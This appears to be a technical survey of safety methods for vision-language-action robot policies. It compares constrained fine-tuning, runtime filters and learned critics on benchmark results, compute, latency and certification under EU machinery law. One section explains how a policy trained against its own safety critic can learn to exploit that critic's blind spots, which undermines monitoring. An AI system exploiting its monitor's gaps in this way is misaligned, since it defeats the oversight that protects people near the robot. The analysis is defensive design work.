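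Nguyen and colleagues tested a check on two frozen SafeVLA policies, one trained only for the task and one trained with the safety constraint. The check normally lets the policy's action through, and steps in mainly when that action would repeat one that has just failed or caused a collision, or would end the task too early. It then ranks up to 13 candidate actions by the policy's probabilities, with penalties for recent harm and for repetition. The replacement must normally be no more than about 400 times less probable than the policy's most probable action.

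The table gives success, with or without violations, and average cost.

| Task | Task-only policy | Task-only with check | Safety-trained policy | Safety-trained with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 89.4% / 1.66 | 89.4% / 1.63 | 92.5% / 0.40 | 93.1% / 0.34 |
| Find an object | 78.0% / 7.97 | 75.5% / 3.39 | 85.0% / 1.12 | 85.0% / 0.86 |
| Find and pick up | 48.8% / 15.05 | 51.2% / 10.78 | 57.0% / 3.47 | 55.8% / 3.01 |

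Summed over the three tasks, safety training alone removed 80% of the cost, the check alone removed 36%, and both together removed 83%. If the two had worked independently, the check would have removed about 36% of the cost left after training, but it removed 16%. The two safeguards seem to overlap, probably because both reduce repeated bumping into the same obstacle.

The check depends on information that a real robot doesn't have. It reads the simulator's collision reports, the distance to the target, and the safety costs, including those for fragile and dangerous objects. The benchmark adds up these same costs to score the policy. The check also responds to the outcome of the last action, so it is better suited to preventing a second collision than a first one.

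This may explain why the check produced few additional clean episodes. In a rerun of the hardest task in a modified simulator, the safety-trained policy succeeded without a violation in 28.5% of episodes on its own and 27.9% with the check. Nguyen and colleagues chose the check's settings using about 10% of the test episodes, and they call the six comparisons descriptive.

More forceful checks did more harm. Applying the same risk score at every step halved the safety-trained policy's cost on the hardest task, but reduced success from 57.0% to 36.6%. Another version with hand-written rules for each task raised that policy's cost by 38%.

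The runtime layer can also reduce violations more than fine-tuning does. *CarryOn* (2026) tests a geometric shield with π0.5 on the LIBERO-Safety benchmark. The original policy had violations in 71.1% of episodes, and adding the shield cut this to 22.7%. The version that Cui and colleagues had fine-tuned on their collision-free demonstrations had violations in 52.6% without the shield. That fine-tuning used imitation with no safety cost, so it is a weaker form of training than SafeVLA's.

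### Training a policy to work with its filter

Training can also prepare a policy for a filter's corrections without teaching it to avoid hazards. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested this on a real arm with an obstacle blocking the direct path in every test run. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer. All versions of the policy learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more. The baseline's extra demonstrations were also ordinary, while those for the other versions followed varied paths, either with no obstacle in the way or around one.

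Trained on ordinary demonstrations, π0.5 hit the obstacle in every run. Adding a geometric filter prevented all collisions, but the arm then finished only one run in 20 on each task. With varied demonstrations and the same filter, it finished between 65% and 90% of runs, still without a collision. Demonstrations with no obstacle were enough to reach 65% and 75% on the two tasks, so the policy apparently needed training on finishing from unusual positions more than on avoiding obstacles.

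The filter was still necessary. Without it, the policies trained on varied demonstrations avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% and 65% of runs with familiar obstacles, and in 50% and 35% with unfamiliar ones. With the filter, they had no collisions in any run, though each setting had only 20 runs.

*Turning Safety into Competence* compares adding a filter after constrained training with using the filter throughout training. The filter consists of a learned critic and a fallback policy. Simulated four-legged robots race each other to a touchdown line, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The table shows the results with matched opponents and in a version where one robot attacks and the other defends.

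| Method | Matched game: wins / safe episodes | Attack and defence: wins / safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian training | 37.2% / 69.1% | 63.0% / 67.6% |
| Lagrangian training, filter added afterwards | 44.6% / 91.5% | 49.5% / 75.7% |
| Filter used in training and afterwards | 76.5% / 90.0% | 77.5% / 87.9% |

Adding the filter after training made the constrained policy safer in both games, but it won less often in the second. A policy trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter intervened often. These policies are small networks that receive exact positions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to VLA policies.

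Another way to reduce interventions is to train the policy to imitate its filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a loss that pulls the policy's action towards the action the filter would have substituted.

### One critic in both roles

Using one critic for both training and the runtime check is convenient and dates back at least to *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), which uses its critic to constrain policy updates and screen actions. But once a policy has been trained against the critic, the critic's scores are no longer independent evidence that the policy is safe.

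Suppose a policy proposes 100 unsafe actions in 10,000 decisions. At run time, the critic blocks 90 of them and misses 10, all involving transparent glasses. Now suppose developers first train the policy against this critic, and the policy learns to avoid 80 of the 90. Training doesn't reduce the 10 involving glasses, because the critic doesn't recognise them as unsafe. Of the 20 unsafe actions that remain, the critic catches 10, so its detection rate has fallen from 90% to 50% although the critic hasn't changed.

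Training has reduced the justified vetoes from 90 to 10, which is useful, but the robot still makes 10 unsafe movements, as many as with the runtime check alone. A different critic that also detects 90% of unsafe actions, but whose errors are unrelated to the first critic's, would catch 18 of the 20 that the policy still proposes and miss 2.

The reused critic could do even worse than this. ShieldVLA's update shifts the policy towards actions that the critic scores higher. If the critic wrongly gives a high score to reaching past the glass, training makes that movement more likely, and the number of missed hazards grows.

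The 2020 critic deliberately overestimates risk, and ShieldVLA uses the lower of two estimates for its arm policy. These partial remedies make it harder for the policy to benefit from a score that is too high by chance, but neither helps with a hazard missing from the critic's input or labels. ShieldVLA's critic also keeps training on the policy's latest behaviour, which can correct an error once the policy starts to exploit it. However, its labels come from a vision-language model, so if that model doesn't recognise the glass as a hazard, more training won't fix the critic.

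The robot games offer some indirect evidence that reuse need not be harmful. In the matched game, the policy trained with the filter was about as safe as the best policies that had the same filter added after training. In the attack and defence game, it was safer than all of them. But the simulator ended the game whenever a real violation occurred, whatever the filter's critic had predicted. This gave the policy a separate reason not to exploit the filter's errors. A policy trained only on a critic's scores would lack that reason.

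The tests by Nguyen and colleagues can't settle the question either. SafeVLA's training, the added check and the final score all use the simulator's definitions of a hazard, so all three would miss a danger outside those definitions. Huang and colleagues paired varied demonstrations with a geometric filter, which is more independent because it locates obstacles with its own detector and depth measurements. But Li and colleagues warn that layered defences can issue contradictory commands, and note that researchers mostly study runtime guardrails, monitors and fail-safes in isolation.

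None of these experiments measures how much a critic's detection rate drops after a large VLA policy has trained against it. Tayal and Nambi were well placed to measure this, but they discarded the critic after training. Engineers could test it fairly simply by recording the fine-tuned policy, having people or a simulator mark the remaining violations, and comparing how many the training critic flags with how many a critic not used in training flags.

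## Computing, unsafe data and response time

Constrained fine-tuning uses a lot of computing before deployment but adds none afterwards. A separate safety critic usually takes less computing to build, but it runs at every step and can slow the robot's reactions. Combining them requires the computing for both. Both approaches usually need examples of accidents to learn from.

### Training compute

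Zhang and colleagues trained SafeVLA on 8 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Training took 15 million simulated steps each for finding an object and picking one up, and 25 million for the combined task. At 4,096 steps per update, this required about 3,700 updates for each simpler task and 6,100 for the combined one. If a real robot needed one second per step, 15 million steps would take 174 days of nonstop movement.

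The SafeVLA paper doesn't report how many hours this took. The closest estimate comes from Tayal and Nambi, who used SafeVLA's update recipe on the same household tasks and trained a safety critic alongside the policy. On eight B200 GPUs, 15 million steps took 400 GPU-hours (about two days) and 25 million took 700 (about three and a half days). At these rates, SafeVLA's three tasks would need about 1,500 GPU-hours, and probably more on the older H100s. Fine-tuning the much larger OpenVLA-OFT for Tayal and Nambi's arm-reaching task took 192 GPU-hours.

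SafeVLA's policy is small, whereas *SafeDojo* trains a policy with 7 billion parameters. *SafeDojo* used 8 A800 GPUs to fine-tune the video model and 32 to train the policy, although the policy received only 20 to 100 updates. Each of the 16 benchmark tasks needed its own policy training run, so one hour per run would total 512 GPU-hours. The paper doesn't report how long a run takes.

SafeDojo's safety head, by contrast, trained on a single GPU. But the large network that feeds a small head also takes computation. *SafeLoop* reduces the computation needed for training by freezing its 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, but the robot has to run that whole model for every new risk estimate. SafeDojo uses its head and video model only during training, so they add no computation at run time.

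Geometric filters need little or no training. Agarwal's uses existing models and needs none. *Your Model Already Knows* describes its filter as training-free, but the researchers fine-tuned the object detector it relies on.

### Unsafe experience

Of these papers, only *SafeDojo* compares how many accidents two methods need. On its benchmark, training one policy with SafeVLA's method on the tasks that vary object positions produced 4,282 unsafe trajectories. SafeDojo used its 750 recorded collisions for each group of four tasks.

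SafeDojo reports 5.71 SafeVLA accidents for each of its own, but doesn't specify whether the SafeVLA policy covered one task or all four. If it covered only one, a fairer comparison is SafeVLA's 4,282 accidents against SafeDojo's 188 per task, or about 23 to 1. All these accidents happened in simulation, so the difference matters mainly to a developer without a good simulator. For its real-robot tests, SafeDojo used 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe real data.

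An external critic also needs unsafe examples. SafeLoop collected its examples by running the frozen policies on all four standard groups of LIBERO tasks in simulation. Hazards were rare, so the training set included extra segments from just before they occurred. For the real robot, no simulator could label hazards automatically, so people labelled video clips by hand.

In these two experiments, the external critic needed labels from the real robot, but the retrained policy didn't. *SafeLoop* reports that each new type of hazard needs its own labelled examples, but not how many clips people labelled, how many of those clips showed a hazard, or whether anyone staged the hazards.

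Labelling takes little computing time when an exact simulator is available. Bolla labelled about 739,000 candidate movements to train critics. Based on the times reported for the exact-simulator filter, simulating one candidate takes roughly 0.35 seconds. The whole set would take about 72 hours, or 12 hours with six simulations in parallel. However, decisions with both safe and unsafe candidates are scarce.

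Geometric filters need no accident data, a major advantage for hazards that nobody wants to stage, such as a collision with a person.

### Delay at every decision

A retrained policy adds no delay, because the robot runs the same network with different weights. The delay from external checks varies widely. Most of the simulated robots here receive 20 commands per second, so a check on every command must finish within 50 milliseconds.

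Agarwal timed a geometric filter on a laptop. Correcting a command took 2.0 milliseconds, and updating the obstacle's position took 3.1 milliseconds on every fifth step. Naming and locating the obstacle took 1.6 seconds, once, at the start of the episode. Each call to the policy took 177 milliseconds, even after Agarwal had roughly halved its computation. Halving the computation lowered task success by about 4 percentage points when the filter was on and an obstacle moved 30 cm.

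The attention-guided filter takes an average of 49.3 milliseconds per step: about 19 to detect objects, 9 to locate them in 3D, 9 to identify the target and 11 to correct the command. Running at 20 Hz allows 50 milliseconds per step, so some steps may take too long. The researchers ran the policy and the filter on separate workstation GPUs. On a single GPU, the policy would add about 30 milliseconds per step, bringing the total to nearly 80.

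*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports response times for a learned critic that takes the safety rule as text. In the fast mode, when the critic vetoes the policy's action, a safe action from a second network replaces it, and each step takes about 43 milliseconds. The slower mode samples actions and looks for a safe one close to the policy's proposal. This preserves more task performance but takes over 200 milliseconds, which is too slow for real-time use on the hardware tested.

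| Check | Time per check | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal's geometric filter | 2 ms, plus 3 ms every fifth step | 50 ms |
| Language-conditioned critic, replacing the action | About 43 ms | 50 ms |
| Attention-guided filter | 49 ms | 50 ms |
| Language-conditioned critic, sampling actions | Over 200 ms | 50 ms |
| *SafeLoop*'s hazard predictor | Not published | 1 s between decisions |
| Exact simulator, first proposal safe | 0.3 to 0.4 s | 0.25 s |
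| Exact simulator, first proposal unsafe | 5 to 8 s | 0.25 s |

Bolla's exact-simulator filter is too slow even when nothing is wrong. It simulates 1.5 to 1.8 candidates per decision on average, which takes roughly 0.5 to 0.6 seconds of computing for every 0.25 seconds of movement. Hard decisions are the main problem, because the arm would have to wait several seconds with a hazard nearby. Bolla's timings come from a machine with only eight virtual processor cores, and more would help because the candidates can be simulated in parallel.

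SafeLoop gets around the time limit by running its predictor in parallel with the policy. The policy keeps issuing 20 commands per second, and the controller decides about once a second whether to intervene.

Simulated results can hide these delays. The simulator waited for the language-conditioned filter to finish, so slow computing didn't affect the filter's reported task performance. SafeLoop's simulated tests also ran the predictor in step with the controller. The paper treats this as equivalent to running them in parallel, which is true only if the predictor finishes before the next decision. SafeLoop's real-robot trials are better evidence that the delay is tolerable, at least on the three tasks tested.

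Agarwal also ran the complete loop on the laptop with a small physical robot arm. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs and completed 11 runs with the filter, compared with 11 of 16 and 13 without it.

### How far the arm moves between checks

An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 50 cm between checks at 1 Hz and 2.5 cm at 20 Hz. At 1 Hz, it could cross half a table before the controller can next intervene.

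The distance needed to stop safely is longer still, because the check takes time to compute and the arm takes time to brake:

$$d = v\,(T + L) + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Here $v$ is the arm's speed, $T$ the time between checks, $L$ the computing time and $b$ the braking deceleration. The formula covers the worst case, in which the hazard appears just after a check. If the arm brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, braking adds 5 cm. With the attention-guided filter, which takes 49 milliseconds to compute, and checks at 20 Hz, the arm travels about 10 cm in total before stopping. With a 1 Hz check that takes 0.2 seconds to compute, it travels 65 cm.

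A slow check can still work if it predicts far enough ahead. In the 1 Hz example, the critic would need to recognise a collision about 1.4 seconds before it happens (1 second between checks, 0.2 for computing and 0.2 for braking). The *SafeLoop* paper doesn't give the length of its prediction horizon. Slower movement also helps because it shortens the distance the arm covers between SafeLoop's decisions, which is 20 cm at 20 cm per second.

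Retraining a policy doesn't make it process images more often. According to *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark that tests policies under different hardware settings, OpenVLA-OFT processes new images only once per chunk of eight actions, or every 400 milliseconds at 20 Hz. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 20 cm in that time. A filter that checks every command can react sooner.

How often a filter needs new information depends on how fast the obstacle moves. Agarwal varied how often the filter updated the position of an obstacle moving at 5 cm per second, while the filter still corrected every command. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision.

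| Time between position updates | Obstacle movement between updates | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1 s | Up to 5 cm | 22.8% to 24.8% |
| 2 s | 10 cm | 28.4% |
| 4 s | 20 cm | 30.0% |
| Never updated | Whole path | 30.3% |

Updating once a second was nearly as good as updating at every step. But a person's hand moving at 1 metre per second would travel a metre between updates, so these results don't justify slow tracking around people.

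### When retraining pays for itself

Developers pay for retraining again with each new policy or safety rule, while they pay for the filter at every decision. Suppose the policy or the rules change $N$ times. Each retraining costs $R$, adapting the external check instead costs $F$, and running the check costs $f$ per decision. Over $D$ decisions, retraining costs $NR$ and the external check costs $NF + Df$. The two are equal at

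$$D^* = \frac{N\,(R - F)}{f}$$

Beyond $D^*$ decisions, retraining is cheaper.

Energy gives a rough idea of the scale. Tayal and Nambi's 400 GPU-hours would use 400 kilowatt-hours if each GPU draws one kilowatt. Agarwal's filter uses about 84 joules in a 15-second episode, based on the laptop measurements, and 71 of those go on naming and locating the obstacle at the start. That averages 0.28 joules per command. If adapting the filter costs nothing, one retraining uses as much energy as

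$$D^* = \frac{400 \times 3{,}600{,}000}{0.28} \approx 5 \text{ billion commands}$$

At 20 commands per second, one robot would need about eight years of nonstop operation to reach that break-even point, and a fleet of 100 would need about a month. If a learned critic with a large backbone drew an extra 100 watts, one robot would break even in five and a half months and the fleet in less than two days.

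The size of the fleet therefore matters as much as the method. A laboratory with one robot and a policy that changes every few weeks would usually save energy by using the external check. A company running the same policy on thousands of robots would probably save energy by retraining, if one training run covers all the tasks. If each task needs its own specialist copy, as in SafeDojo, $R$ grows with the number of tasks.

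This calculation leaves out hardware, engineers' time and the cost of accidents, any of which could matter more than electricity. It also assumes that both options are equally safe and that the check is fast enough to use. A filter that takes six seconds to check a quarter of a second of movement would be too slow, however much it saved in training.

The published figures don't allow a proper comparison. SafeVLA and SafeDojo report GPU counts without hours, and SafeLoop reports neither its training compute nor the compute its predictor uses at runtime. None of these papers measures the compute needed for both retraining and a learned runtime critic on the same policy. The most useful missing number is probably the time SafeLoop's predictor takes per estimate, because it would show how fast an arm can safely move under its supervision.

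## Replacing, inspecting and certifying the safety part

Over time, a robot operator may adopt a newer base policy, add a safety rule, buy a different robot, or learn about a hazard from an accident. After each of these, someone has to collect examples, retrain whatever depends on them and repeat the tests. Most of the entries below are inferences from how each method works, because few experiments have tested these changes directly.

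| Change | Learned critic, frozen policy | Geometric filter, frozen policy | Constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base policy | Test on the new policy's recordings, probably retrain, reset the threshold | No retraining if the commands have the same format; retest task success | Repeat the training and every test |
| New rule | Label examples, retrain the head, reset the threshold | Add a shape or limit; retest the affected tasks | Add a cost and suitable scenes, retrain, retest all tasks |
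| New robot | Label images from the new robot, fine-tune the critic, retest recovery | Measure the arm's shape, speed and braking; retest | Retrain in a simulation of the new robot, retest all tasks |
| Hazard found after an accident | Replay the recording, then repair the critic, threshold or recovery | Replay the recording, then repair the detector or shapes | Rebuild the scene in simulation, retrain, retest all tasks |

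### A new base policy

Constrained fine-tuning puts the safety training in the policy's weights, so a new policy starts without it. Developers can reuse the simulator, the hazard tests and the scenes, but they have to repeat the full retraining.

When the policy is replaced, more of the safety part may be reusable if it sits outside the policy. The controller in *SafeLoop* receives 49 numbers, none of which come from inside the policy. For each of three recent moments, it gets nine joint and gripper readings, four risk forecasts and two estimates of whether a hazard is already under way. The other four numbers describe the episode, such as whether a rollback is available. The same design worked with π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, though the paper doesn't state whether the researchers retrained any part for each policy.

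The controller can be reused with a new predictor only if the four forecasts keep their meaning. If the new predictor gives a risk of 0.9 where the old one gave 0.6, the controller will roll back too often. The forecasts seem to help the controller transfer to unfamiliar tasks. A controller trained without a hazard predictor did well on the ten tasks it had practised but worse on unfamiliar ones. Overall, it completed 53.9% of episodes, compared with 59.6% for SafeLoop.

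The predictor is harder to transfer to a new policy because it learned from recordings of a particular one. Suppose the old policy often reached towards a glass and then turned aside. In its recordings, a hand close to a glass rarely led to a collision, so the predictor learned to give that situation a low risk score. A new policy that doesn't turn aside will hit the glass, and the predictor may give no warning. Critics that read a policy's internal features, such as SAFE, need retraining in any case.

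SafeLoop's results don't measure how a predictor trained on one policy performs on another. An operator can find out by running the new policy with the critic connected but unable to intervene, then comparing the critic's scores with what happened. The threshold's calibration guarantee doesn't cover the new policy until someone repeats the calibration.

### A new rule

Suppose a laboratory decides that the arm may no longer carry open containers over a laptop. Engineers can set a geometric filter to forbid the space above the laptop while the hand holds an open container. The filter needs a detector that recognises laptops and open containers.

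A learned critic needs examples of the new violation. According to the SafeLoop paper, the amount of data depends mainly on how many kinds of hazard the predictor has to cover. The controller already handles object hazards, so it could probably stay the same if the new violation counts as one. A critic that takes its rule as text might need no new training, but someone would still have to test whether its scores follow the new rule.

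For constrained fine-tuning, developers write the rule as a cost, add scenes where the policy can break it, and train again. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, tried a lighter kind of retraining. (A different group developed SafeVLA.) They scored 1,600 recorded episodes of π0.5 against safety rules and formed 607 pairs in which both episodes started from the same position and completed the task, but only one obeyed the rules. They then trained a small LoRA correction to make the policy favor the safe episode in each pair.

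The share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. For a new rule, developers could relabel old recordings instead of starting again in a simulator, provided the recordings include successful attempts that follow the rule and others that break it. However, the same rules determined both the training labels and the final score, so the result doesn't establish whether the policy became safer in ways the rules don't measure.

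New rules also need exceptions. SafeVLA-Bench normally limits the tilt of a carried object to 15 degrees, but it drops the limit for putting a bottle in a wine rack, which requires tilting the bottle. The exception covers the whole episode, so the benchmark can miss a dangerous tilt before the bottle reaches the rack. Under every approach, an exception that is too narrow blocks the task, and one that is too broad hides real violations.

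### A new robot

SafeLoop's move to real hardware, with a retrained predictor and an unchanged controller, is the clearest case of partial reuse. Nine joint and gripper readings fit the simulated arm, which has seven joints and two fingers, but the real setup had two arms with six joints each. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers converted one into the other, so another team would have to work this out for its own robot.

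A geometric filter needs no labelled accidents for a new robot, but its constants have to match the new arm. In the AEGIS example, a command $u$ moved the hand at $0.2u$ metres per second, so at a gap of 1 cm the filter allowed a command of 0.5. If a new arm moves twice as fast for the same command and nobody updates the constant, that command moves the hand at 0.2 metres per second. The hand then covers the 1 cm gap in one 0.05-second step and touches the glass, although the filter calculated that the movement was safe.

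A retrained policy may need the most work to adapt to a different robot. SafeVLA's policy chooses among 20 actions designed for one wheeled robot, and the safety costs used in its training come from a simulator of that robot. A robot with different movements needs a new simulation and new training, followed by tests on the real machine.

### A hazard found after an accident

Suppose the arm knocks over a transparent vase. With a separate critic, engineers can replay the recording and find out which part failed:

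- If the score stayed low, the critic didn't recognise the hazard and needs new labelled examples.
- If the score rose to 0.72 but the threshold was 0.8, a lower threshold would have caught it.
- If the critic vetoed the movement in time, the recovery failed, and retraining the critic won't help.

Lowering the threshold to fix the second case affects every task, though it looks like the easiest repair. Developers can use old logs to estimate the increase in false vetoes. If 50 of 10,000 past safe decisions scored above 0.8 and 130 scored above 0.7, lowering the threshold to 0.7 would raise false vetoes from 5 to 13 per 1,000 safe decisions.

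With a retrained policy, the recording contains only images and movements. Engineers would have to rebuild the scene in simulation, check that the policy makes the same mistake there, and retrain it with similar scenes added. Retraining changes the weights used for every task, so they would also have to retest tasks that don't involve vases.

### What an inspector can examine

A log that records only vetoes is of little use after a missed hazard. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a hypothetical accident of this kind. A forklift's learned braking system fails to recognise a person and never brakes, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

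The log therefore has to contain every score. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second for 2,000 working hours a year would produce 144 million entries, or about 14 gigabytes at 100 bytes each. Investigators would also need the images behind the scores, and one 50-kilobyte image per decision would add about 7 terabytes. An operator could save space by keeping only the images taken around vetoes and accidents, but this would discard images of near misses that the critic didn't detect.

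Engineers can also test a critic without moving a robot, by feeding it recordings with known outcomes. If it catches all of about 3,000 recorded hazards, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 hazards of that kind. They can reuse the recordings to test the next version of the critic, but not to test a retrained policy, because a policy's movements change what happens next. Each version of the policy therefore needs new episodes. Even if the critic passes its test, the robot can still be unsafe if the recovery fails.

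A learned critic is opaque too, so the advantage of keeping it separate is easy to overstate. An inspector can't tell from a score of 0.93 what the network responded to, and Tetteh and Fleming found a danger score that apparently reacted to how typical a scene looked. A geometric filter can record that it measured a gap of 1.2 cm and slowed the hand, and an inspector can check the gap with a ruler. Hu and colleagues argue for explicit limits at run time partly because training alone leaves the robot's behaviour dependent on a network's probabilistic output. But their filter still depends on learned perception, so an inspector can check its calculations more easily than the perception behind them.

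### Test suites as evidence

Evidence that a retrained policy is safe has to come from its behaviour in tests. Zhang and colleagues built Safety-CHORES, the household tasks and hazards used to train and test SafeVLA. They group the evidence into behaviour in unseen or altered scenes, in rare events, and on tasks the robot can't complete. A shared test suite also lets outsiders compare a new method with an old one, as Tayal and Nambi did with ShieldVLA and SafeVLA.

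SafeVLA-Bench scores ordinary tasks instead of specially built dangerous ones. It leaves the LIBERO and RoboCasa tasks unchanged and checks recordings against eight kinds of limit, covering contact forces, disturbed objects, tilting, slipping grips, joint torque and collisions of the arm with itself. For each limit, it also measures how badly the robot broke it. The force limit is 200 newtons and the severe level is 400, so the severity is

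$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{force} - 200}{400 - 200}\right)$$

for any force above the limit. A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 300 scores 0.5, and one of 500 scores 1.

Fan and colleagues tested 24 policies. All 15 that completed more than 90% of the LIBERO tasks still broke a rule in 18% to 28% of episodes. In the RoboCasa kitchens, each policy broke a rule in 38% to 56% of its successes. The policy with the highest success rate there, 81.9%, ranked sixth of nine on safety. An inspector therefore can't use task success in place of safety tests.

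Violation counts still need interpretation. On one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every policy broke a rule in every successful episode. The policies may all be unsafe, or the task may require contact that the rule forbids. Brief impacts are also hard to measure in simulation, and the median force violation on LIBERO lasted only one control step. Few results come from hardware, although in a small trial on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful episodes were unsafe.

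Suites also define success differently. Cui and colleagues count safety as part of success in LIBERO-Safety, so their success rates aren't comparable with ordinary LIBERO scores. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) varies the scene, the instruction's wording and the camera images separately. Changes to the scene or images reduced safety far more than ordinary rewording did, so an inspector with limited time should probably concentrate on scene and image changes.

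The largest gap is in testing for harm to people, which machinery law exists mainly to prevent. SafeVLA-Bench scenes contain no humans, and Fan and colleagues state that their safety rate doesn't certify physical safety. Safety-CHORES measures mainly damage to objects and collisions with furniture. The same suites could test a filtered policy, but this gap would remain.

### A trusted supervisor for an untrusted controller

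Engineers have long had to use complex software that performs well but that nobody can fully verify. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes one solution, the Simplex architecture, which pairs the complex controller with a simple one that performs less well but that engineers can analyse thoroughly. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main flight controller has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

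The complex controller may act only while the simple one could still take over safely. If $R$ is the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe, and $f$ predicts the next state, the switching rule is

$$u_t = \begin{cases} u^{\text{complex}}_t & \text{if } f(s_t, u^{\text{complex}}_t) \in R \\ u^{\text{simple}}_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the simple controller only brakes, and the arm travels 2.5 cm in one control step and needs 5 cm to stop. If the glass is 8 cm away, the policy may take another step, because 5.5 cm will remain. At 7 cm, only 4.5 cm would remain, so the arm has to brake now.

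This check doesn't depend on anything inside the policy, so an operator can replace the policy without repeating the safety analysis. The braking filter of Römer and colleagues follows the same pattern. Aircraft engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. The standards organisation ASTM International published a standard practice for it, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021.

A learned critic doesn't fit the trusted role well. The safety argument in Simplex depends on a switch and a fallback that engineers can verify. If the switch is a critic built on a network with 3 billion parameters, engineers have replaced one network they can't verify with another. Recovery RL is structured like a Simplex system, with a task policy, a switch and a fallback, but all three are learned. SafeLoop's collision check on the rollback path is closer to conventional engineering, but SafeLoop still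 uses learned risk scores to choose when to retreat and where to go.

A more defensible design keeps a small, verified check next to the motors and places the learned critic above it. The verified check enforces speed limits, braking distances and forbidden zones. The critic can only make the robot more cautious, and any retreat it triggers must also pass the verified check. If the critic misses a hazard, the robot is no less safe than it would be without a critic. The verified check protects people and objects whose positions the sensors can measure reliably, but it gives no guarantee against spilled water or a slipping grip, where the critic would be the only protection. Li and colleagues list certified robustness and unified runtime safety architectures among the open problems for VLA policies.

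### European machinery law

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. This exemption probably covers many of the robots in these experiments, but a company that sells such a robot for factory work has to comply.

The Regulation defines a safety component as a physical or digital part, including software, that performs a safety function, is sold separately, and isn't necessary for the machine to work. A critic sold as an add-on for other companies' robots fits this definition closely if it protects people. The Regulation also lists two categories for machine learning, one for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and one for similar systems that a manufacturer builds into its own machine. The European Parliament's *Regulation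 on machinery products* confirms in its summary that an outside body has to assess whether products in both categories comply.

For a built-in system, this special assessment covers only that system, not the whole machine. This favours a separate critic, because the assessor can concentrate on the critic, its threshold and its recovery behaviour. If a manufacturer instead relies on a policy's safety training to protect people, the policy arguably becomes the system that performs the safety function. The assessor would then have to examine a network with billions of parameters that also controls the rest of the robot's behaviour. A manufacturer could avoid this by relying on fences or a verified speed limit, but the safety training would then not count in the assessment.

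The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before sale. Cristal Standards (2025), a commercial blog, argues that it does, because the network's behaviour evolved during training. If that reading is wrong, a frozen critic could fall outside the machine-learning categories, but the general requirements for safety software would still apply.

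Several of these requirements bear directly on the choice between the two approaches:

- Self-evolving systems with some autonomy must be able to record data on safety-related decisions made by software, and the data must be kept for one year. A critic's log of scores and thresholds fits this well. For a retrained policy, it is less clear what the record of a safety decision would be.
- The machine must be able to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. If the policy is the safety software, every new set of weights belongs in it.
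- Neither operators nor the machine may change settings in ways that could create a hazard. An operator who raises a critic's threshold to avoid false vetoes could break this rule, and so could a critic that keeps learning on the job.
- Protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command. This is hard to reconcile with Agarwal's filter, which executes the policy's original command when it finds no safe one.
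- Where applicable, users must be able to test the safety functions. An operator can place a dummy obstacle in front of a filtered robot and check for a veto, but a retrained policy has no separate function to trigger.

The decision records are only for showing compliance when a national authority makes a justified request. The rule therefore doesn't give workers' representatives access to them, although Ståhl and Romani argue that these representatives need to be able to trace failures.

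An update counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it calls for certain new protective measures. A customer's independent fine-tuning is therefore more likely to qualify than regular retraining that the manufacturer planned.

The rules for AI are also still changing. Machinery was due to come under the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, but an amendment in July 2026 means they no longer apply to it directly (Council of the European Union, 2026). The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, all of which matter for a hazard found after an accident.

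Until then, manufacturers can use technical standards written for the AI Act to show compliance. Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full, even though no harmonised AI standards exist under it yet.

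### Robot standards and the reliability they expect

ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218:2025, covers industrial robots, and the second part covers their installation and use. The first part excludes household robots and service robots in places open to the public, so it wouldn't apply to a commercial version of SafeVLA's household robot. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the European Union recognised both parts on 7 September 2026, but under the old Machinery Directive, which expires in January.

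The new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists clearer reliability requirements for two classes of robot among the main changes. The 2011 edition required performance level d and category 3 from ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems. Level d means that a safety function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours on average, and category 3 means that a single fault must not disable it.

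These measures were designed for faults in switches, wiring and computers, and they fit a learned critic poorly. Running the critic on two computers protects against either one failing, but if both run the same network, both will miss the same transparent vase.

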